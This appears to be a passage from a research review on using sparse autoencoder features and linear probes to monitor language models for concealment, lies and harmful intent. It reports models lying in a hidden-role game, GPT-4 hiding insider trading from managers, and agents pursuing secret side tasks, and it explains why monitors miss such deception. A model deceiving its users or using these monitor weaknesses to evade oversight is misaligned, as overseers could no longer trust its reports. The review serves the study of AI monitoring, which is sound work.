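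The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the behaviour has no stable direction of its own. If every act of concealment added the same direction to the activations, whatever the subject, an SAE could represent that direction as easily as it represents a cue. We can't determine from the mathematics whether concealment does this.

Changing what the autoencoder reconstructs can help. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In one test, they used SAE features to detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one approach and tries another. They contrast "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without the word "wait", with "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but doesn't backtrack. When they removed the cue words from backtracking passages, a feature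 from the passage-level SAE detected 66% of them, while features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the two token-level designs. This design trains some features to behave similarly on neighbouring tokens so that they pick up meaning more than wording. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it had the best detection rate on the original reasoning passages, so its results on natural text did not reveal the failure.

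Averaging over a passage is less clearly helpful for monitoring intent. A passage's topic stays constant from one token to the next, so the averaged features may be even more likely to respond to discussion of concealment.

### From reasoning to intent

People who compare honest with dishonest text to find a deception feature can confuse wording with behaviour, which is the same weakness Ma and colleagues found in the evidence they studied. Their percentages, however, don't apply to deception features.

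Concealment should in one way be harder to detect than reasoning. Written reasoning usually contains words such as "so" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words at least finds most of the reasoning. People who are hiding something seldom write "conceal" or "secret". Text full of those words is mostly fiction, accusation, advice or confession. A feature that detects them would therefore activate mostly on text about concealment and miss most attempts to conceal something.

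There are also reasons to think deception features might do better. The largest model Ma and colleagues studied has 12 billion parameters, and none of their dictionaries had more than about 65,000 features. Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, which a detector of particular words could not do. These features would probably still respond if the text were reworded. But they could still be responding to a topic, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether a feature distinguishes discussing something from doing it.

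A model may also represent an aim more uniformly than it represents reasoning. If it hides one fact throughout a long answer, it might represent that aim in the same way at every step. This is only a guess, which could be tested by varying the words independently of the act of hiding.

### Four replies that separate words from acts

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this kind of design to linear probes for *evaluation awareness*, meaning a model's internal representation that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from casual user messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, the standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it recognised none of the casually worded test items. A probe trained on all four combinations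 of format and purpose misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every casually worded test item. But those test items all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise the dataset.

The same design works for a "concealment" feature. Suppose that an assistant booked a hotel for the wrong week and spent €180 of the user's budget on changing it. The user asks how the trip is looking. Here are four invented replies:

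| | Conceals the €180 | Discloses the €180 |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the vocabulary** | A: "Nothing is hidden and there are no secret costs. The hotel is booked for the right week." | B: "I won't hide this or keep it secret. I booked the wrong week, and the change cost €180." |
| **Avoids the vocabulary** | C: "The hotel is booked for the right week, and everything is ready for your trip." | D: "I booked the wrong week at first, and the change cost €180. The hotel is right now." |

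Reply C matters most to a monitor, because it contains no suspicious word and, on its face, nothing false. Now suppose that a dictionary has four features, all labelled "concealment", with these invented activations:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | What it seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Words such as "hidden" and "secret" |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | The situation, such as a costly mistake |
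| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Claims to have nothing to hide |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 | Concealment |

Someone who compared only a suspicious-sounding lie with a plain honest answer would be comparing A with D, and features 1, 3 and 4 would all look excellent. With all four replies, two averages separate the influences:

effect of concealing = (A + C − B − D) / 2

effect of vocabulary = (A + B − C − D) / 2

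Feature 1 scores 0.5 for concealing and 8.5 for vocabulary, while feature 4 scores 6.5 and 0.5. Feature 3 scores 4 and 5, so it looks partly useful even though it is inactive on C. It is therefore important to report all four activations as well as the averages.

Only feature 4 activates strongly on A and C and weakly on B and D, which is the pattern that would support a reading of intent. But both disclosing replies admit a mistake, so the feature might instead respond to the absence of an admission.

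A stricter test is to keep reply C word for word and change what came before it. If the record the model sees contains no mistake and no extra cost, C is a complete answer. If the user has said not to bother them with costs under €200, the model has permission to omit the €180. A feature that tracks an aim to conceal should be active on C in the original situation and inactive in both variations. A feature that stays active when the user has given permission is probably tracking the omission or the mistake rather than an aim to conceal.

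### Running the test on a real feature

One hotel booking proves very little, so a usable version of the test needs many situations and some precautions:

1. Choose the feature, the layer and the activation threshold on one set of situations, and test them on another.
2. Write all four replies for each situation, with similar length and tone. Vary the subject, so that a feature for money or travel can't pass. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether each reply conceals anything.
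3. Measure the feature over the whole of the model's reply, and leave out the user's message.
4. Add stories about concealment, refusals to help with it, warnings against it, and unrelated text with words such as "secret" inserted. A feature that is as active on these as on C will cause false alarms, and even a low rate matters in a system that reads millions of conversations.
5. Put the same prompt before the concealing and the disclosing replies.
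6. Repeat the test with replies that the model writes itself.

Measuring a feature across the whole reply is important. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that features for concepts are often active at scattered positions, so a measurement at the last token could easily miss them. Using the highest activation in the reply avoids this problem, but that value tends to be larger in longer replies, which is another reason to compare replies of similar length.

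Using the same prompt for true and false answers keeps a detector from scoring well just by recognizing the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in linear probes. Models answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. Each probe was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. One probe reads the model's activations while it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.90 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but the false answers could then be identified from the prompt alone. When true and false answers both followed the prompt for the flat-earther or a similar character, the score fell to 0.33.

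Many of the probes were apparently detecting whether an answer followed instructions. In another test, where only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. An experimenter who tells a model to conceal the €180 in one condition and disclose it in the other could make the same error with an SAE feature, which might respond to the instruction or to the model's compliance with it.

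Placing prewritten replies after a shared prompt solves that problem, but the model then processes a concealment that somebody else wrote, and may have no aim of its own. Instructing the model to deceive may not produce an intent to deceive either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may take such an instruction as a request to play a deceptive character, without intending to make anyone believe something false.

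A better test would give the model a reason to conceal the cost without telling it to, for example by saying that its rating depends on staying within budget, and then compare the replies that conceal the cost with those that don't. However, models may conceal very rarely under these conditions. If only ten replies conceal the cost and the feature is active on eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

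## Deception that the labelled features miss

An inactive "concealment" feature is good evidence that a model is concealing nothing only if the feature is usually active when the model does conceal something. Suppose 10% of replies conceal something, and the feature is active on 1% of the replies that don't. If it is active on 95% of the replies that do, finding it inactive lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to 0.6%. If it is active on only 10% of them, the probability falls only to 9.2%.

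Researchers seldom know this rate for a deception feature. Missing or overly specific features, absorption and an incomplete reconstruction can all make it low.

### One activation and four dictionaries

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the direction for "secrecy" be (1, 0), the direction for "finance" (0, 1) and the direction for "insider dealing" (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. When the model processes text about someone who buys shares on a confidential tip, its activation is (3, 4).

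A dictionary with all three features can rebuild this activation exactly in two ways. It can use 3 units of secrecy and 4 of finance, or 5 units of insider dealing, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second. Training therefore favours the second, in which the secrecy feature is 0.

An encoder can easily produce this result. If the row for secrecy is (1, −0.75), the feature's value is 3 for the activation (3, 0), which contains secrecy and no finance. For the secret trade, (3, 4), its value is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. The feature would pass a test on surprise parties and love affairs but miss the trade. A linear probe along (1, 0) gives 3 for both activations. The insider-dealing feature can have the row (5/3, 5/4) and a bias of −5, which gives 5 for (3, 4) and 0 for (3, 0) and (0, 4).

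For any positive strengths a and b, two perpendicular directions add a + b to the sparsity penalty as separate features and √(a² + b²) as a single one, which is always less. But a merged feature fits only one ratio of a to b and takes up a place in the dictionary, so merging is useful mainly for combinations that recur often.

What happens to the secrecy in (3, 4) depends on which features the dictionary contains (the readings ignore the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes):

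| Features in the dictionary | Readings on (3, 4) | Where the secrecy went |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, finance | Secrecy 3, finance 4 | It shows up under its own label |
| Secrecy, finance, insider dealing | Insider dealing 5 | Absorption: a specific feature has taken it over |
| Finance, insider dealing, other specific kinds of secret | Insider dealing 5 | Splitting: there is no general feature to watch |
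| Finance | Finance 4 | Missing concept: it stays in the reconstruction error, (3, 0) |

Only the dictionary limited to finance loses information. With absorption or splitting, the reconstruction still contains 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of secrecy, but under another label. The label "insider dealing" would probably alarm an observer, but a labelling model could easily call the same feature "share trading", which would alarm nobody.

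One quick way to check an inactive feature is to skip the encoder and take the dot product of the activation with the feature's own direction, which gives 3 in this example. In a real model, other directions overlap with this one and would add to the result, so a positive value is only a reason to look further.

### Absorption in real dictionaries

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem feature absorption and measured it on spelling, where the right answer is known. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the single SAE feature that best matched each probe.

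One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", a word that the S probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it was active at about five times the S feature's usual strength, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation. Ablating it hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from this feature, ablating it had no significant effect.

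The researchers reproduced the problem with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, a small SAE recovered each of them. When the researchers made one feature (the specific one) occur only alongside another (the general one), the SAE's general feature became inactive whenever both occurred, and its specific feature took on the general one's direction. Many kinds of deception have this structure. For example, insider dealing nearly always involves secrecy, so an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving "secrecy" inactive whenever "insider dealing" is active.

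Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because they included only cases where the letter's main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated. They name deceptive behaviour as something people would want a feature to track fully. It is harder to measure how often a "secrecy" feature has such gaps, because there is no answer key for secrecy as there is for spelling.

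Feature splitting was a milder problem. In one dictionary, the feature for words starting with L had split into two, one for capitals and one for lower case, and anyone who knows this can monitor both. Secrecy is harder to monitor this way because it has no such short list of parts.

### Concepts without a feature, and features that drop out

A dictionary can also be too small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if an SAE has fewer features than the model has concepts, and some concepts tend to occur together, it mixes parts of those concepts into the same feature. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models. The mixing is worse in narrower dictionaries, whereas absorption is worse in wider ones.

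A strong sparsity penalty can remove specific concepts altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. They assume that k related concepts are present at once, and that each consists of a shared direction of length 1 plus a perpendicular direction of its own, of length α. The penalty here is λ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Encoding the concepts separately costs λk and leaves no error. Encoding only what they share costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared feature is at least as cheap when

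λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above that, a dictionary might have one feature for financial wrongdoing and none that distinguishes hiding a loss from causing one. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, though here the general feature replaces the specific ones. The formula predicted the switch well in simulations, and dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a very small language model, showed a related pattern.

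Whatever no feature captures stays in the reconstruction error, and Smith and colleagues found signs that this can include information a monitor needs.

Even when an SAE has the relevant feature, rewording the text can stop it from activating. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features, by checking whether features active on a passage were also active on a paraphrase. Common features nearly always stayed active. Rare features stayed active less often as k rose from 32 to 128, with the rate falling from 64.5% to 49.7% averaged over three dictionary sizes, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size by itself made almost no difference.

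The cause is apparently that many features score close to the cutoff. With a larger k, the lowest-scoring selected features and the highest-scoring unselected ones have very similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. The active features nearest the cutoff dropped out of 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to keep features ranked above their closest competitors, which raised the rate for rare features by about nine percentage points.

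Some of these dropouts are legitimate, because a feature for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes the word. Also, most of the experiments used GPT-2. But "rare" in this study means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and the averages exclude rarer features. A feature for treacherous turns would be active far less often than that.

These results make it hard to choose how sparse a dictionary should be. Allowing more active features reduced absorption in the spelling experiments but made rare features less reliable in the TopK SAEs.

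### Lies in a game of hidden roles

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a small study by four independent researchers, is the most direct test of labelled deception features during outright lies. It adapts the board game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to opposing parties and hide their roles. The model reads a prewritten history of five rounds and takes over in the sixth as the Fascist Leader. Its side wins if the other players elect it president, and two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces that rule, and the incoming president can pardon offenders.

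All 38 models tested lied about their party at least once. All six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs in place of the political parties also did. At least some of the lies were clearly deliberate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was the Fascist Leader, that nobody could check, and that it could therefore claim to be a Liberal. Other cases are less certain, because the rules in the prompt include a sample turn that begins by telling the model it is "Player C, a Liberal", and DeLeeuw and colleagues report that smaller models were often confused about their role.

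They looked for deception features in Gemma 2 with a public Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features, searching the automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four features that they expected to be active were inactive during most of the lies:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

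The same four features were inactive on selected examples from an earlier study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid this from its managers. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active during the lies.

The secrecy feature should not count as a success, because the game is about secret roles and the feature may have been responding to that topic. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't report how active it was when a model answered honestly, and they give no activation values for the other four features. In an appendix, they describe the secrecy feature and two of those four as "consistently flagged", but don't make clear whether this refers to the keyword search or to the lies.

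The features may have been inactive for several reasons. More specific features, perhaps for campaign speeches or party games, may have absorbed the general ones. The labels may be wrong. The model may also have represented its answer as something other than deception, because bluffing is a normal move in this game and the prompt begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. In that case, the features' inactivity would have been correct. Training a linear probe on other lies, or measuring activations along each feature's own direction, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

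### Steering that did not stop the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to control lying in Llama 3.3 70B with a Goodfire steering tool that sets a feature anywhere from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They used the Snails and Slugs version and adjusted more than 100 features, chosen by hand for labels related to deception, identity, scheming and similar ideas. Suppressing a single deception feature never produced an honest answer. The Slug leader claimed to be a Snail whether "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. The tool did work on topics, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

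This is weaker evidence than it seems, because suppressing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. In the worked example, setting "secrecy" to zero on (3, 4) doesn't change the reconstruction, and all 3 units of secrecy remain inside "insider dealing". If the deception features were inactive during the lies, as DeLeeuw and colleagues say they mostly were, it isn't surprising that suppressing them didn't stop the lies. The lie at +1 isn't surprising either, because strengthening a deception feature shouldn't make the model honest.

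Three exceptions are more informative:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximising "articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology.
- Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

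The labels were a poor guide to what the features would do. A feature with a label about grammar produced admissions, and one with a label about the victims of deceit produced lies. Adjusting features for identity often made the model output only repeated phrases such as "I am". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that some features may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them stops the model from both lying and playing.

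### What separated trading from refusing

For comparison, DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario. They sorted a Llama 70B model's replies into those that made the trade, those that identified it but didn't make it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals and which made up most of the replies. They then ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between trades and refusals, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. Trades and refusals formed visible clusters, both with a labelled dictionary for Llama 8B and with an unlabelled one for Llama 70B.

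The researchers list "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns" as the most discriminating features in the labelled dictionary. None of these labels refers to deceit, and such features would differ between a reply that places an order and one that declines to. The experiment also doesn't compare lies with honest answers, because a model can make an illegal trade without hiding it, and the researchers didn't sort replies by whether they hid anything. The features may represent concealment as well as trading, but the result fits equally well if they represent only trading.

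DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no budget for computing, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They report that Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, but according to a note to their results, only two of the ten trials remained. They relied on automatic labels, and nobody has replicated the study. The study is a good reason not to search a dictionary for "deception" and trust the results, but it doesn't show that the lies leave no trace in the features.

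*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 27B, covering several types of lie. The feature-based probes did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. This suggests that an SAE can preserve much of the information about deception even if no single feature with a suitable label shows it. Using that information requires labelled examples of lies, which people had hoped to do without.

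### Whether larger dictionaries would help

These failures might be due to dictionaries that were too small or badly trained. Making them larger would not obviously help, because absorption was worse in wider dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, also found that larger dictionaries tended to reconstruct activations better but could isolate concepts less well, unless the design was hierarchical.

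The Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries together and adds up their separate reconstruction errors. Suppose the inner dictionary contains "secrecy" and "finance", and only the outer one adds "insider dealing". Take an activation with a secrecy component of 3 and a finance component of 4. If "insider dealing" absorbs the other two features, so that both are 0, the outer dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the inner one has a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very large.

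The Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption on spelling. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE, using dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and an average of 40 active features per token. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and the standard one needed three. The drawbacks were modest. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

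Bussmann and colleagues also reported much better scores on two tests of whether features isolate single concepts, but this evidence for the design is less secure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests could fall as an SAE received more training, and recommended against using either. That audit didn't cover the absorption test, so the improvement there still stands. But the nesting protects only general features that are useful enough to be included in an inner dictionary. A feature for "the model is hiding something from its user" may not meet that condition, though one for "words starting with S" easily does.

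Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more general argument for size. They assume that every activation is the sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. Under some further conditions, they prove that a well-trained dictionary of m features recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C · T(m)

Here T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common ones, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

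A dictionary with too few features learns what Peng and colleagues call molecules, which are mixtures of atoms. In the worked example, "insider dealing" is a molecule of secrecy and finance. Molecules give a new explanation of feature splitting. When a general concept has two specific kinds and the dictionary has only one feature available for them, that feature covers the whole family. With two features, each covers one kind with the general concept mixed in, and no feature covers both kinds. With three, the general feature returns.

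The researchers found this pattern in SAEs for Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of words starting with "ap". These figures fell to 24% and 34% at 2,048 features, then rose to 95% and 93% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries have as many active features as the largest, so the main cause may have been that the limit on active features was too strict. They predict that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had the same fault.

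Features were also more stable across dictionary sizes than many researchers had thought. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, though a match only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is fairly loose.

It is unclear how far this carries over to monitoring. Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search and don't write replies. They name the residual stream as a natural next step. Their theorem also favours common atoms. If an atom's frequency fell with the square of its rank, the theorem would guarantee recovery of a number of atoms proportional to √m, and √131,072 is only 362. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But an aim that a model rarely has would still be among the last to get a feature, and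 would get one only if the training text included examples of it.

Peng and colleagues also raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Over the same range, Huang and colleagues found that rare features became less reliable in GPT-2. A larger dictionary could therefore recover a general secrecy feature that still fails to activate when the model words its secret differently.

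## Detecting harmful intent across many conversations

A team with labelled examples can look for harm or deceit in a model's activations without searching a dictionary for a suitable label. It can train a linear probe on the activations themselves, or a small classifier that combines several SAE features. Several groups have compared the two approaches, which shows how well features perform when the correct labels are known. Some comparisons cover a user's harmful intent or statements that researchers have labelled as lies, and others cover unrelated tasks such as classifying headlines or finding personal data. A detector can do very well on any of these tasks without detecting a hidden aim of the model.

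### How AUROC works

Most of the comparisons report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one with an AUROC well below 0.5 is ranking the examples backwards.

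AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare harmful prompts are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means a detector with an excellent AUROC can be useless on real traffic.

### A test with unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to do so.

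The researchers took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To some of the harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made harmless look-alikes by asking for something innocent about a harmful text, such as how many words it contained. This gave them 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 examples, called out-of-distribution, came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and look-alikes that were not in the training data, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

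The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. After the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. Classifiers that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect in distribution but distinctly worse out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. The extra chat training closed only about half the gap.

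The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE was discarding useful information. This lowered performance by 0.002 on new prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. If these figures are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, a probe that misranked about one pair in 1,000 on that set would misrank about one in 20 after reconstruction. The discarded information was most useful on unfamiliar prompts, which are the most important ones for a monitor to classify correctly.

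The probe worked about as well when it read only the marker that ends the user's turn. The model has written nothing at that point, so the probe must be detecting what the model has recognised in the request. Detecting this is valuable for catching misuse, but it gives no information about what the model will do.

### Why the features did worse

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and think that more than one is probably right:

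- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. That would be a basic problem for monitoring with features, unless the concept is merely vague. But if it is vague, it is surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
- The model may use suitable concepts that the SAE has learned badly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
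- The dictionary may represent misleading cues as cleanly as the real signal, in which case limiting a classifier to a few features wouldn't lead it to the right ones.

Later work supports the idea that SAEs learn the concepts badly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts, in combinations that had not occurred in training. A new jailbreak wrapped around an old request is arguably such a combination. The SAEs failed to identify the right concepts. The paper then replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. This didn't help when the method used the SAEs' directions, but it was nearly perfect with the true ones. The SAEs had therefore learned the wrong directions, which a better encoder alone would not have fixed.

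Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed the conclusion in the comments on the DeepMind study. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

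Another commenter raised a concern more relevant to reading intent. The model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, even though the feature was the better guide to the model. The commenter suggested testing whether detectors can predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. The DeepMind study deliberately left refusal out of its labels, so its results can't show whether detectors can do this.

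### More than a hundred other tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with other methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They focused on conditions where they expected meaningful features to help most: very little training data, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels in the training data, and test examples unlike the training ones.

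They tried to measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, an SAE classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. For the other two conditions, they compared an SAE classifier directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the probe did better on average in both.

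A feature that detects a concept almost perfectly in one language can be a poor monitor in another. In a test of recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature whose label mentioned living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was completely inactive on the French phrase. Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet do respond across languages, but testing the living-room feature only in English would not have revealed its failure in French.

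The team also checked whether misleading cues explained the failures. They had a language model rank the features in three classifiers by relevance, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC of two classifiers on unfamiliar data by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than they had lost by moving to that data, so the useful features themselves evidently failed to generalise.

None of the 113 tasks involves a model's intent. Most are simpler than detecting intent, which makes the result more worrying for anyone hoping to recognise a hidden aim with a few features.

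### Detectors for lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to detect deceptive answers by language models. One method adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" to the conversation, fills in the answer "No", and reads the model's activations at that point. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, this method separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly. Apollo also tried SAE features and, according to Smith and colleagues, found that ordinary linear probes did better.

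Yoo and Skapars (2026) used Apollo's datasets to examine how well a deception probe transfers from one situation to another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, they trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the relevant information, but the role-play examples had led the first probe to rely on the wrong directions.

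They partly fixed this by limiting the probe to directions that a language model expected to carry over to other kinds of deception. The model described and rated the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Using only the 19 highest-rated directions raised the probe's score from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. These directions are not SAE features, but Marks had argued for using features in a similar way. He thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

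SAE features nearly matched the original activations of Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, published in July 2026. Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained each probe on 1,000 examples containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for the simplest type of probe. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of the test dataset itself, reading the activations at Apollo's follow-up question:

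| What the model lied about | Original activations | SAE features | Original, trained on the same lies | SAE, trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself, to persuade the user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

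Both kinds of probe were close to useless on three of the four datasets, so their near-tie is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. Both did better when trained on the kind of lies they were tested on, so the harder problem was apparently finding training examples that resemble those lies.

The AUROCs in the last row are well below 0.5, so both probes tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Suppose someone trains a probe only in situations where the model is expected to tell the truth. The true answer and the expected answer are then always the same, so the training data can't determine which one the probe detects. When the model is expected to lie, the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for detecting them add up to exactly 1. A probe that scores 0.3 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.7 as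 a detector of the expected answer.

More specialised probes may help. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. But a team can only match probes to types of deception it has already thought of.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous lies, the kind a monitor for hidden aims would need to find.

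A much larger and more varied training set seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. They tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly did not try to detect deceptive intent. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a secret side task, asking each agent after every step whether it had done anything the user had not requested. The best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

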